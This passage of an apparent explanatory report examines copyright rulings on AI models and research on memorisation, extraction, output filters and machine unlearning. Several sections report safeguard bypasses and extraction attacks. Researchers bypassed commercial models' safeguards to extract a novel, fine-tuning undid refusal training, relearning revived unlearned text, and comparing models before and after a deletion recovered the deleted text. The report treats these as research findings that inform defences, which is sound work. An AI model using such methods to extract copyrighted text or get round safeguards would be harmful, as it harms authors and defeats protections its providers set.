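If a model contains a copy of a song, offering the model in Germany can infringe copyright there, no matter where the company trained it. In the Suno case, the court also applied American law to rule on training that had happened in the US. The Freelance reports that German law on collecting societies gave GEMA the right to sue in Germany and that the judges spent 30 pages on fair use. They found that Suno had no lawful access to the songs because it had got around YouTube's download restrictions to take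 them. So a provider that trains in the US may have to defend its fair use argument before European judges, who may be less receptive to it than the judges in San Francisco were.

### When does an output infringe, and who is liable?

Gemini can look up current web pages and use them to write an answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The text in the answer then comes from those pages, not necessarily from Gemini's training data. Most of Szpunar's practical guidance concerns such answers.

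He starts from the principle that nobody owns the news. The press publishers' right covers how an article expresses something, and a chatbot may report the same facts. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, he proposes that a chatbot's use of an article falls under this right in two situations. The first is when the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall. The second is when its answer recognisably reuses so much of the article's expression that the user no longer needs to read the original. If this happens systematically in answers on the subject, the chatbot generally also infringes the separate right to make the article available to the public.

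The second situation is open to argument, because a short summary may tell readers everything they wanted to know without borrowing any phrasing, while a long quotation may make them want to read the rest. Under Szpunar's test the short summary is lawful, since a summary that replaces the article infringes only if it also contains recognisable expression from it. Publishers who lose visitors to such summaries will find that unsatisfying. This part of the opinion leaves Google a lot of freedom, although Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presents the opinion as bad news for the company.

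The example that Like Company itself gave shows how hard the test may be to meet. According to Rijo, the company's website had reported that a Hungarian singer wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When asked to summarise the article, Gemini described a 25-metre pool and critics who feared for the environment, neither of which was in the original. Szpunar thought this answer probably didn't infringe. An inaccurate summary may mislead the reader, but it is less likely to copy the article.

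When a chatbot's answer infringes copyright, the provider is liable if infringing use is inherent to its business model, or if it hasn't taken appropriate measures to counter such use credibly and effectively. A provider whose chatbot occasionally repeats too much of an article could therefore avoid liability by showing that it had made a serious effort to prevent this, for example through technical safeguards. Filters, however good, wouldn't protect a provider that sells near-verbatim news digests, because infringing use is inherent to that business.

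Advocate General Szpunar doesn't specify which measures would be enough. Cornelißen suggests telling the model not to quote at length, limiting the length of borrowed passages and comparing the answer with the source. Szpunar thinks Google seems to have taken appropriate measures. Schrepel lists this statement among 34 claims about the market in the opinion, 18 of them unsourced. As with the Code of Practice, providers have to decide for themselves what is "appropriate", and here a court may later disagree.

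National courts have so far been willing to hold providers responsible for their models' outputs. In GEMA v OpenAI, the Munich court held OpenAI, not its users, liable for the reproduced lyrics because very simple prompts had been enough to obtain them. In Suno's case, the ban covers outputs that closely imitate six well-known songs, according to The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*. Even in London, where Getty won only a small part of its case, the judge held Stability liable for trade mark infringement because some images from early versions of Stable Diffusion carried Getty's watermark.

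The best-known US dispute over outputs is between The New York Times and OpenAI. The newspaper sued in December 2023, citing examples of ChatGPT's underlying model reproducing long passages of its articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed manipulative prompts to get them. In April 2025 the judge let the main claims go ahead, including the claim that OpenAI contributed to infringement by its users. The judge decided only that the newspaper had alleged enough to continue, and left fair use for later. The rulings for Anthropic and Meta don't settle the matter. The plaintiffs in Bartz hadn't alleged that Claude's answers copied their books, and those in Kadrey couldn't get Llama to produce more than about 50 words from any of their books.

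Good safeguards can end a copyright dispute over a model's outputs. Getty withdrew its claim over Stable Diffusion's outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them. When a system retrieves an article to answer a question, the provider can also check the answer against that article before the user sees it. When a model reproduces a song from its training data, there is no retrieved text to check against, so the provider would have to compare the answer with everything the model was trained on.

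## Do larger models reproduce more of their training texts, and can that be prevented?

A model memorises training text when it stores the text in its parameters and can reproduce it closely. Extraction means getting that text back out of the model. Stored text can't be read directly from the parameters, so extraction is the main evidence that a model has memorised it.

Within a family of models, the larger ones usually memorise more, though how often a text appears in the training data also matters a great deal. Providers can prevent much of this memorisation or keep the memorised text out of the model's output, but the most widely copied works are the hardest to protect.

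### How to measure memorisation

The usual test of memorization gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. In older studies the model always chose the most likely next token, so it either reproduced a passage or didn't. Most chatbots choose tokens partly at random, so they can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) therefore calculate how likely the model is to produce the continuation in one attempt, by multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens. If the model gives each of the 50 tokens a probability of 90%, the whole continuation has a probability of about 0.5%.

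As with repeated attacks on a safeguard, if one attempt yields a passage with probability q, then n independent attempts yield it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. With q = 0.01, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 100 attempts have about a 63% chance of producing the passage and 500 have about a 99% chance.

The number of attempts, n, therefore matters in court. If a model has a 1% chance of reproducing a passage on each attempt, a publisher's lawyer who makes 500 attempts will almost certainly have a copy to show the judge, while a reader who asks once will probably not see it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that the case against a developer is stronger when simple prompts are enough, and that someone who runs hundreds or thousands of prompts to get one copy should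 bear some of the responsibility. OpenAI made much the same argument in its reply to The New York Times.

But if a million users of a popular model each make one attempt, the model will produce about 10,000 copies. Hayes and colleagues chose not to recommend a value for n, because the acceptable risk depends on whether the text is, say, a harmless stock phrase or a private phone number that may do harm the first time it appears.

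A match between a model's output and an existing text doesn't always prove that the model memorised the text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that contains a passage and an instruction to repeat it, which a model can follow whether or not it trained on the passage. Researchers therefore run the same test on text that can't have been in the training data. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted only if the model's probability of generating it is at least 0.1%. When they tested Meta's Llama models on books published after the models were trained, only copyright notices and popular quotations reached that level.

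### Size, repetition and prompt length

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. They deliberately sampled a lot of repeated text, so the increase with model size is more informative than the share itself. Passages were also more likely to be extractable when they occurred more often in the training data or when the prompt was longer. The largest model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

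To test whether larger models are just better at guessing, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and common phrases, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

Guessing explains some matches, and apparently a larger share of them as models grow. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) uses a stricter measure that discounts text a model could have predicted without memorising it. By this measure, larger models still memorised more passages, but these generally made up a smaller share of all matches. Short matches are weak evidence of memorisation, since up to 90% of the apparent cases didn't count as memorised when the text to be completed was a name only four tokens long.

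Giving a model only one attempt at each text makes memorisation look rarer than it is. Hayes and colleagues tested two Pythia models on 10,000 emails from the company Enron. With one attempt per email and no randomness in the choice of words, the 2.8-billion-parameter model completed 1.3% of the emails and the 12-billion-parameter model completed 3.07%. With randomness and as many attempts as needed, the figures rose to 9.04% and 16.07%.

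Tests for exact copies also miss passages copied with trivial changes. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) counted passages that differed from the original by up to five token edits. By this measure, Llama 2 yielded 240 overlapping passages from *The Great Gatsby* at 7 billion parameters, 535 at 13 billion and 4,324 at 70 billion. An exact test would have missed 1,606 of the passages from the largest model, some of them because of a stray space next to a dash.

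### Whole books in open-weight models

Copyright protects individual works, so an author needs to know how much of her own book a model can reproduce, not the average across many texts. In their 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. The table shows how much of two novels each model can reproduce in 50-token pieces, with at least the stated probability per attempt.

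| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
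| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the case against Meta, wrote *Sandman Slim*. He could hardly have shown that Llama copied this book, while J. K. Rowling would have had plenty of evidence. The researchers generated a nearly exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* novel from Llama 3.1 70B, starting from its opening words.

Most of the 200 books, like Kadrey's, showed little memorisation. Llama 3.1 70B's extraction rate for random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6%, although the model had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. A provider could truthfully report the low average and still have a serious memorisation problem with particular authors' books.

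Models of similar size can memorise very different amounts of the same book, so size is only part of the explanation. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek V1 67B had memorised about 4% and Qwen 2.5 72B about 6%. Newer Llama versions also tended to memorise more than older ones of similar size. The cause is probably the training data or how often the model was trained on each book, and a provider can control both.

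The result also depends on how much of the book the tester supplies. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A low score on a test with short prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model won't reproduce a book when given longer ones.

### How much text fits into a model

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated the limit on how much a model can memorise by training small models on random strings. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. When trained on ordinary text instead, they memorised until they reached this limit and then relied more on general patterns.

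At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, it has about one bit for every 500 tokens, far too little to store them all. But a model with 70 billion parameters could hold about 31 gigabytes, enough for some 50,000 long novels at about 600 kilobytes of plain text each, if it stored nothing else.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a different estimate of 2 to 4 bits, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) arrives at about 0.8 bits in a different setup. Even the lowest estimate leaves room for more than 10,000 novels. The capacity limit supports providers' claim that a model is not a copy of its entire training data, but it doesn't show whether the model has memorized a particular book.

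### Commercial models

The companies behind commercial models rarely disclose their size, so outsiders can't measure its effect. They can still test whether the safeguards prevent extraction. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report tests from August and September 2025 on four commercial models. They recovered the following shares of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, nearly word for word:

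| Model | Share of the book |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Gemini and Grok complied without any attempt to bypass their safeguards. Claude and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards, and GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter. The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a ranking. *Harry Potter* isn't typical. The researchers tried 11 books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less.

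All four models are old, and providers may have improved their safeguards since. But the results undermine the claim that extraction works only on open models without protection.

### Removing duplicates

A provider can reduce memorisation before training by deduplicating the data, which means using software to find repeated passages or documents and keep only one copy of each. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that one 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times in a widely used web dataset. Models trained on the cleaned data produced memorised text a tenth as often. They also needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy, so deduplication, unlike most safeguards, can save money.

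The benefit of deduplication depends on finding the duplicates, though. The developers of Pythia deduplicated the training data for some of their models, but *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) found only slightly less extractable text in these than in the models trained on the original data, because the method had been too coarse. Small changes are enough to hide a copy from deduplication. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers planted ten copies of a passage in the training data and replaced four tokens in each. They measured how well they could tell that the model had trained on the passage, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for exact copies.

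A bestseller exists in several editions and is widely quoted. A provider that removed all the editions and quotations from its training data would also lose book reviews and literary criticism. Carlini and colleagues found that models memorise some passages after only a few repetitions, so even thorough deduplication does not prevent all memorisation.

### Skipping tokens in training

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) proposed a different approach, "goldfish loss", in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* It leaves some tokens, for example a quarter of them, out of the calculation used to adjust the model's parameters. The model still processes these tokens as context, but it is never trained to predict them at that point in the text. If it later begins to reproduce the passage, it has no memorized token to fill each gap, so its output soon departs from the original.

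The gaps must be in the same places in every copy of a text, or the model would learn from one copy the tokens skipped in another. The software therefore computes a number from the 13 tokens before each token and uses it to determine whether to skip that token, so the same 13 tokens always give the same result.

The effect of the gaps adds up quickly. Suppose a model has memorised a text so well that it predicts each token with 99.9% probability. It then has a 77% chance of reciting 256 tokens without a mistake. If training skipped every third token and the model guesses those with 95% probability, the chance is

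0.999^(2 × 256 / 3) × 0.95^(256 / 3)

or about 1%.

In an extreme test, the researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters 100 times on the same 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorised 84 of them with ordinary training and none with the goldfish loss. The main drawback is that the model learns from fewer tokens. To match ordinary training on 20 billion tokens, a model that skips a quarter of its tokens needs 26.7 billion, and so about a third more training compute. Skipping fewer tokens requires less extra compute, and *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that skipping only 2% prevented long recitations in models of up to 8 billion parameters, with no loss on standard benchmarks.

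*Democratizing AI* (2025) found that the method also works on larger models, reducing exact copying at 70 billion and 405 billion parameters to about the level for text the models hadn't trained on in the experiment. Copying rose slightly in the 405-billion-parameter model, probably because it had already learned the same Wikipedia articles in its original training.

The most realistic evidence comes from Apertus, a pair of open Swiss models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Their developers mixed 10,672 test passages from old books into 15 trillion tokens of training data, repeating some up to 128 times. According to *Apertus* (2025), the models on average reproduced these passages no better than text they had never seen. However, they recited 22 of the passages closely, all from much-copied works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. The training skips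 some tokens, and which ones it skips depends on line breaks and spacing. These differ between web versions of the same text, so the model can learn from one version what it missed in another.

Modern bestsellers could well have the same problem, since they also exist online in many versions. The developers of Apertus made their method more fragile by basing each decision on the 50 preceding tokens, where Hans and colleagues used 13. Using fewer tokens would help, as would ignoring line breaks and spacing. Even with these changes, the goldfish loss would probably protect an obscure novel better than a famous one.

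### Training the model to decline

Providers can also train a finished model to refuse requests for long passages from copyrighted works. This takes little compute compared with the original training, but the model may also refuse to quote a poem that is out of copyright.

Training a model to act as an assistant can make it reproduce less of its training text without removing that text from its parameters. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of Llama 3.1 405B. Before assistant training, the model reproduced up to 92% of a book's words in matching runs of at least five words. Afterwards, it reproduced between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book. Fine-tuning the assistant, which means training it a little further, raised the figure to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

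Matching runs of five words are weak evidence of copying, since many such phrases are common. In the main experiment, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, fine-tuned models reproduced 48.5% of a book on average by this measure, but about three-quarters of the matching words were in runs of fewer than ten words. The long copies are more troubling. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words, whereas its longest run from any of the 81 test books had previously been 26 words.

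Refusal training is therefore a weak safeguard against copying in open-weight models, just as *Deep Ignorance* found it to be against dangerous knowledge. Companies that let customers fine-tune their closed models have a similar problem, because a customer who only wants a writing assistant could end up with one that plagiarises.

### Matching the output against known texts

An output filter compares what the model writes with a collection of protected texts. If a run of words matches, the filter stops the response or makes the model choose a different word. To make it easier to check against everything the model has trained on, the filter can store compact fingerprints of short word sequences instead of the full texts. Ippolito, Choquette and colleagues (2022) built a filter of this kind, but concluded in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*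 that blocking exact copies doesn't solve the problem.

A filter that blocks any exact match of 50 words would pass a 100,000-word novel with every fiftieth word changed, although 98% of the words are the author's. A shorter limit would catch the copy but would also block common phrases, standard contract terms and legitimate quotations.

Translations are even harder for a filter to catch, because a German translation of an English novel shares almost no runs of words with the original. A close paraphrase can also escape. Some countries also protect distinctive fictional characters, which a model can describe in new sentences or draw in a new picture. For images, a filter has to measure visual similarity, and the provider has to decide how similar is too similar. Deduplication and the goldfish loss don't solve this either, because the model can still learn plots, characters and styles. Refusal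 training can at least respond to the meaning of a request, such as a request to translate an entire novel.

### Are output filters enough?

OpenAI and other providers have cited their filters and refusal training in court, and this defence has some legal support. In 2015, when a US appeals court allowed Google to scan books for its search service, it considered how well Google protected the scans. The US Copyright Office said in 2025 that effective limits on a model's output can count in favour of fair use. Most chatbot users aren't trying to extract a novel, so a filter that catches ordinary cases prevents most of the copying that would otherwise happen.

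Gemini's filter often returned an empty response and named the book it had recognised, even after Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned the model. The filter therefore withstood fine-tuning better than the refusal training did. But over many attempts, Gemini still produced about 42% of Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*, one of the books the filter recognised, in runs of more than 50 words.

Liu and colleagues also infer from these responses that Google keeps copies of the books in the system that runs Gemini. That is plausible, though a filter could instead use fingerprints and an index of titles. A provider that keeps full copies for filtering needs a legal basis for them too.

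On this evidence, output filters are worth having for a closed service but aren't enough on their own. Users of an open-weight model can run it without the filters, and filters don't remove the kind of copy that the Munich court found inside OpenAI's models. Deduplication and the goldfish loss reduce how much training text the parameters hold, but only in models that haven't been trained yet.

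## Can a work be removed from a trained model?

Suppose a novelist finds that a trained model can recite parts of her book and asks the provider to remove the book. She could mean any of four things.

| What she may want | What the provider does | Is it routine? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion from the stored dataset | Finds its copies of the book and deletes them | Yes, for the copies it can find |
| Exclusion from future training | Keeps the book out of each new training run | Yes, for the copies it can find |
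| Suppression in outputs | Filters the answers or trains the model to decline | Common, but imperfect |
| Removal from the parameters | Retrains the model without the book, or tries to make it forget | No |

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that a provider can find and delete a work in a dataset but not in a model's parameters. Deleting a book from the dataset or excluding it from future training doesn't change the existing model, which may still recite a chapter. Suppressing the text in the model's outputs changes what users see, but only removing the book from the parameters would undo what the model learned from it.

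### Retraining without the book

The surest way to remove a book's influence is to train a new model on the same data without it. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, the rule of thumb for training compute gives

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, training takes about 4.4 million chip-hours, or 18 days on 10,000 chips. That speed is about 40% of the peak that Epoch AI, a research group, uses in its cost estimates. At $2 per chip-hour, training costs about $9 million. The hourly price is uncertain, since SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% rise in rental prices for Nvidia's H100 chip. The same rise from $2 would bring the cost to about $12 million.

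A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens needs a hundred times the compute, so retraining it would cost about $900 million. That is roughly the scale of the largest models. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $700 million on the same assumptions. The provider would also have to repeat the post-training and the safety tests.

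No provider will spend $9 million to remove one novel, but a provider could collect requests and retrain once for all of them. The Anthropic settlement covers about 482,000 works, according to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). Retraining once to remove that many would cost less than $20 per work for the smaller model and about $1,800 per work for the larger one. Authors would have to wait for the new model, though, and the old one would stay in use until then.

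Providers release new models every few months, but excluding a book from future training keeps it out of the next model only if the provider trains that model from scratch. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as K3, so it probably retains much of what K3 had memorised.

### Splitting the training data into shards

Exact unlearning aims to provide the same guarantee as retraining while using less compute. In the best-known method, SISA, the provider splits the training data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each. The system combines the models' predictions to produce an answer. To remove a book, the provider retrains only the models whose shards contained it. With ten shards and one copy of the book, that takes about a tenth of the compute needed to retrain every model.

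A popular book won't stay in one shard. If k copies or extracts of it land at random in M shards, the expected number of shards affected is

M × (1 − (1 − 1/M)^k)

If 20 copies of a work are spread randomly across ten shards, about 8.8 shards on average will contain at least one copy, so the provider has to retrain almost everything to remove it. *IDSISA* (2026) proposes grouping data that people are likely to want deleted together, and reports that a request then typically affects only two to four of the ten shards. To group the data this way, the provider has to predict deletion requests before training.

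With more shards, each deletion takes less computation, but there are more models to train and store (*SoK*, 2026). Each model learns from less data, and the system has to run all of them to answer a question. For these reasons, *DP2Unlearning* (2025) describes SISA as impractical for large language models. Bogen and colleagues add that a provider can't apply such methods to a model it trained in the ordinary way, such as Llama 3 405B.

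*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) keeps a single model but records its training run precisely enough to replay it without the deleted data. The replay can start from a version of the model saved just before it was first trained on the book. If the training order is random, a book that occurs once appears halfway through the run on average, so the replay takes about half the original compute. A book that occurs 20 times first appears about 5% of the way through on average, so almost the whole run must be repeated. As with sharding, exact removal takes the least compute for obscure books, which models are least likely to have memorised.

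### Training a model to forget

Approximate unlearning starts with the finished model and trains it a little further. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters to make the book's next token less likely. This can soon damage the model's ability to write anything, so most methods also train on text the model should keep. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a variant that makes smaller adjustments once the book's text has become unlikely. A third method, RMU, distorts the model's internal activations when it processes the unwanted material.

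Making a text unlikely isn't the same as undoing its influence. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim to match a model retrained without the data. One common definition compares the two models' chances of any given outcome S, such as reciting the book's first page:

P(unlearned model does S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model does S) + δ

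The same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the two must match exactly. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, and the retrained model has a 1% chance of reciting the page, the unlearned model's chance must be no more than about 1.1%.

Nobody can directly check whether a large model has unlearned a work without doing the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid. Researchers instead test whether the model has forgotten the material, whether it has kept its other abilities, and whether the material comes back after further training. Three benchmarks from 2024 established this approach: TOFU, which uses facts about invented authors; MUSE, which uses news articles and the *Harry Potter* books; and WMDP, which uses questions about dangerous knowledge. TOFU and MUSE include a retrained model for comparison, but Yoon and colleagues note that several later studies using TOFU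 omitted this comparison and counted wrong answers as forgetting.

*SAUL* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the *Harry Potter* books, and the comparison matters a great deal in that test. The table gives the scores out of 100.

| Model | Word-for-word recall | Knowledge of the books | Knowledge it should keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
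| After unlearning with SAUL | 0.0 | 0.8 | 48.3 |

The retrained model scores above zero because some overlap with any text is normal and a model can answer some questions about a book it hasn't read. The unlearned model scored much lower than the retrained model on questions about the books. It would do well on a benchmark that rewards low scores, but a model that refused every question would do equally well. The unlearned model also lost more than a quarter of the knowledge it should have kept. A statistical test for traces of the deleted data still distinguished it from the retrained model, though less clearly than it distinguished the original model from the retrained one.

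*CALIBURN* (2026) tested removing knowledge of *Harry Potter* from Qwen 2.5, another model with 7 billion parameters. Its own method cut the score on questions about the books from 46.3 to 0.75, while the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 71.8 to 66.6. A rival method, SatImp, left a little more knowledge of the books (3.0) but kept the MMLU score at 70.1. NPO barely affected the MMLU score but left about half of the knowledge of the books in place. A provider can therefore remove most of a model's knowledge of one series of books with a small loss of general ability, at least as measured by questions like these.

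Removing many works is harder. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that existing methods damaged Llama 2 more with each successive *Harry Potter* book they removed. The books share so much material that removing one affects the others. The paper's own method reduced the damage. *SUV* (2025) had already reported that existing methods couldn't handle large collections of text without harming performance, and proposed a more selective method.

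Small losses in ability add up over many removals. If each removal reduced a model's remaining ability by a hypothetical 0.1%, a thousand removals in a row would leave it with about 37% of its original ability. A provider could instead process requests in batches. But tests on a handful of books and models of this size provide little evidence of how well a frontier model would work after the removal of the 482,000 works in the Anthropic settlement.

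### Does the forgotten text come back?

In a relearning test, researchers train the unlearned model on a little of the forgotten material and see whether the rest returns. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), models unlearned a tenth of a dataset and were then trained on a random tenth of what they had forgotten. The researchers measured the shortest prompt that made a model complete an answer. With most methods, the forgotten answers became easier to extract again, but one variant of NPO stayed close to the retrained model throughout.

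Other methods do well until they are tested with relearning. *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability, far ahead of most rivals, but its performance still suffered after relearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied the test to versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had unlearned dangerous knowledge. The models treated with RMU and a variant of it had kept their general abilities largely intact, but relearning raised their accuracy on the forgotten topics by 27 and 30 percentage points. Some other models regained little, but only because unlearning had wrecked their general abilities. A provider that reports only resistance to relearning could therefore be describing a model that has lost its general abilities.

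Forgotten material can also return by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data that contains none of the target text tends to revive forgotten content. A model that had never seen the text should not recover it this way. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which rephrasing the question, asking in another language or compressing the model brought back supposedly forgotten information. People who download open-weight models routinely compress and fine-tune them.

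The best results show that a model can resist relearning. After 1,000 steps of relearning on two of five forgotten topics, a model in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) answered only 9 of 60 questions (15%) about the other three. Compressing the model didn't restore any of the forgotten answers. In the same study, accuracy rose back to 58% with a rival method designed to prevent relearning. These tests used factual questions, not whole novels.

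Much of the evidence on novels comes from models that providers had only trained to decline requests for the text. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) disputes the highest figures in Liu and colleagues' study of fine-tuned models. He objects to the five-word matches, notes that the plot summaries in the prompts may have leaked some of the text, and points out that the study had no control experiments. But he accepts that the long copied passages are genuine and considers it well established that fine-tuning can bring out text a model memorised earlier.

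### Similar works without the original

Even full retraining might not give the novelist what she wants. Bogen and colleagues use the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed, copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but included people's own photographs from places such as Disney World. The model still produced a recognisable Mickey Mouse when asked for one by name.

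A model can learn a novel's characters from reviews, plot summaries and fan fiction, even if the provider removes the novel itself from the training data. Removing every text that mentions the characters would also remove a lot of lawful criticism and parody, and there is no obvious way to decide which related texts should stay.

Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) found the same weakness in approximate unlearning in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned small Llama 3.2 models on historical Dutch literature in translation, then used negative preference optimization (NPO) to make the models forget part of it. Exact copying of the forgotten passages fell to zero. Another language model rated the outputs' similarity to the originals on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity in writing style and narrative voice fell from nearly 1 to between 0.25 and 0.35, and similarity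 in plot, characters and setting fell to between 0.15 and 0.35. The outputs still resembled the books more than they had before fine-tuning, and some remained very close to the originals, especially in characters and settings.

These scores don't establish infringement. Scharrenberg and Sun checked the judge only against test cases they designed, and say that legal experts would have to validate it. Some of the remaining similarity may come from genre conventions that anyone is free to use.

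Defenders of unlearning mostly accept that it can't rule out outputs similar to a protected work. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, argue that it can still make infringing outputs less likely, which makes it a useful part of a provider's copyright policy. They would judge it by how often the model produces outputs too close to the protected work. By that standard, a method that stops nearly all word-for-word copying is worth having even if the model still occasionally generates a protected character such as Mickey Mouse.

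Under the definition that Yoon and colleagues prefer, a provider could also reply that the passage doesn't show that unlearning failed if a model retrained without the novel would write the same passage. US copyright law similarly doesn't treat an independently created work as infringing. But Bogen and colleagues warn providers against relying on a comparison with a retrained model in court. The retrained model may have been trained on other copies of the novel or works derived from it, and two training runs can produce different models even from identical data.

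The law may sometimes require only suppression. In a 2019 privacy case, the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results from users in the EU, without necessarily deleting the underlying information. A copyright court could take the same approach to a chatbot that recites a novel. Under the Munich court's reasoning, though, the provider would need an unlearning method that removes the memorised copy, and the relearning results suggest that many current methods don't remove it.

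On balance, defenders of unlearning have a good case for using it as one safeguard among several, but a much weaker case for treating it as proof that a work has been removed. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also calls current solutions immature.

### Late opt-outs and copies beyond recall

Suppose a provider crawls a novelist's website in January, the novelist adds an opt-out in March, and training begins in May. The provider can check the site again before training and drop her pages, but if the January copy was lawful, it is less clear whether the law requires this. The novelist could argue that training makes new copies, which the opt-out forbids. The provider could reply that it is only finishing the analysis for which it lawfully made the first copy. If she opts out in July, after training, the practical remedy is to exclude her pages from the next training run.

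If the opt-out was already in place in January, the provider broke the rules when it copied the pages. Marino and colleagues assume that unlearning can't cure this, because the violation has already happened, but they ask lawmakers to clarify the point. They also want providers to verify opt-outs before acting on them, because someone could otherwise use false requests to damage a competitor's model.

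A provider can't delete copies that others hold. When one developer deletes its copy of Books3, other developers still have theirs. Even if a provider publishes a new version of an open-weight model without the work, the copies people have already downloaded stay in use.

Publishing the new model can even make the deleted text easier to recover, although that model may have no trace of the novel in its parameters. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) describes an attack by someone who has the model from before an exact deletion and can also use the one from after it. The attacker compares the two models' predictions to help identify the deleted text. In some tests, this doubled the share of passages recovered exactly, compared with using the old model alone.

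### What courts and settlements have ordered destroyed

The settlement in Bartz v Anthropic, to which a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, and any copies made from them, except where it has a duty to preserve them. It doesn't require Anthropic to change or destroy Claude. The company stated that neither collection was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. If so, those models had learned nothing from the pirated files that Anthropic could remove.

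Anthropic's settlement also doesn't cover what its models write, so an author whose book Claude recites can still sue. Lieff Cabraser, the law firm that represented the authors, stresses in *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) that the settlement releases no claims based on outputs.

An earlier American privacy case went further. According to IAPP's *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion*, the home camera company Ring had to delete face recordings it had used to train algorithms without consent, along with the "work products" affected by them, unless this was technically infeasible. For a general-purpose model, the meaning of "infeasible" would be open to dispute, because retraining is technically possible but may cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

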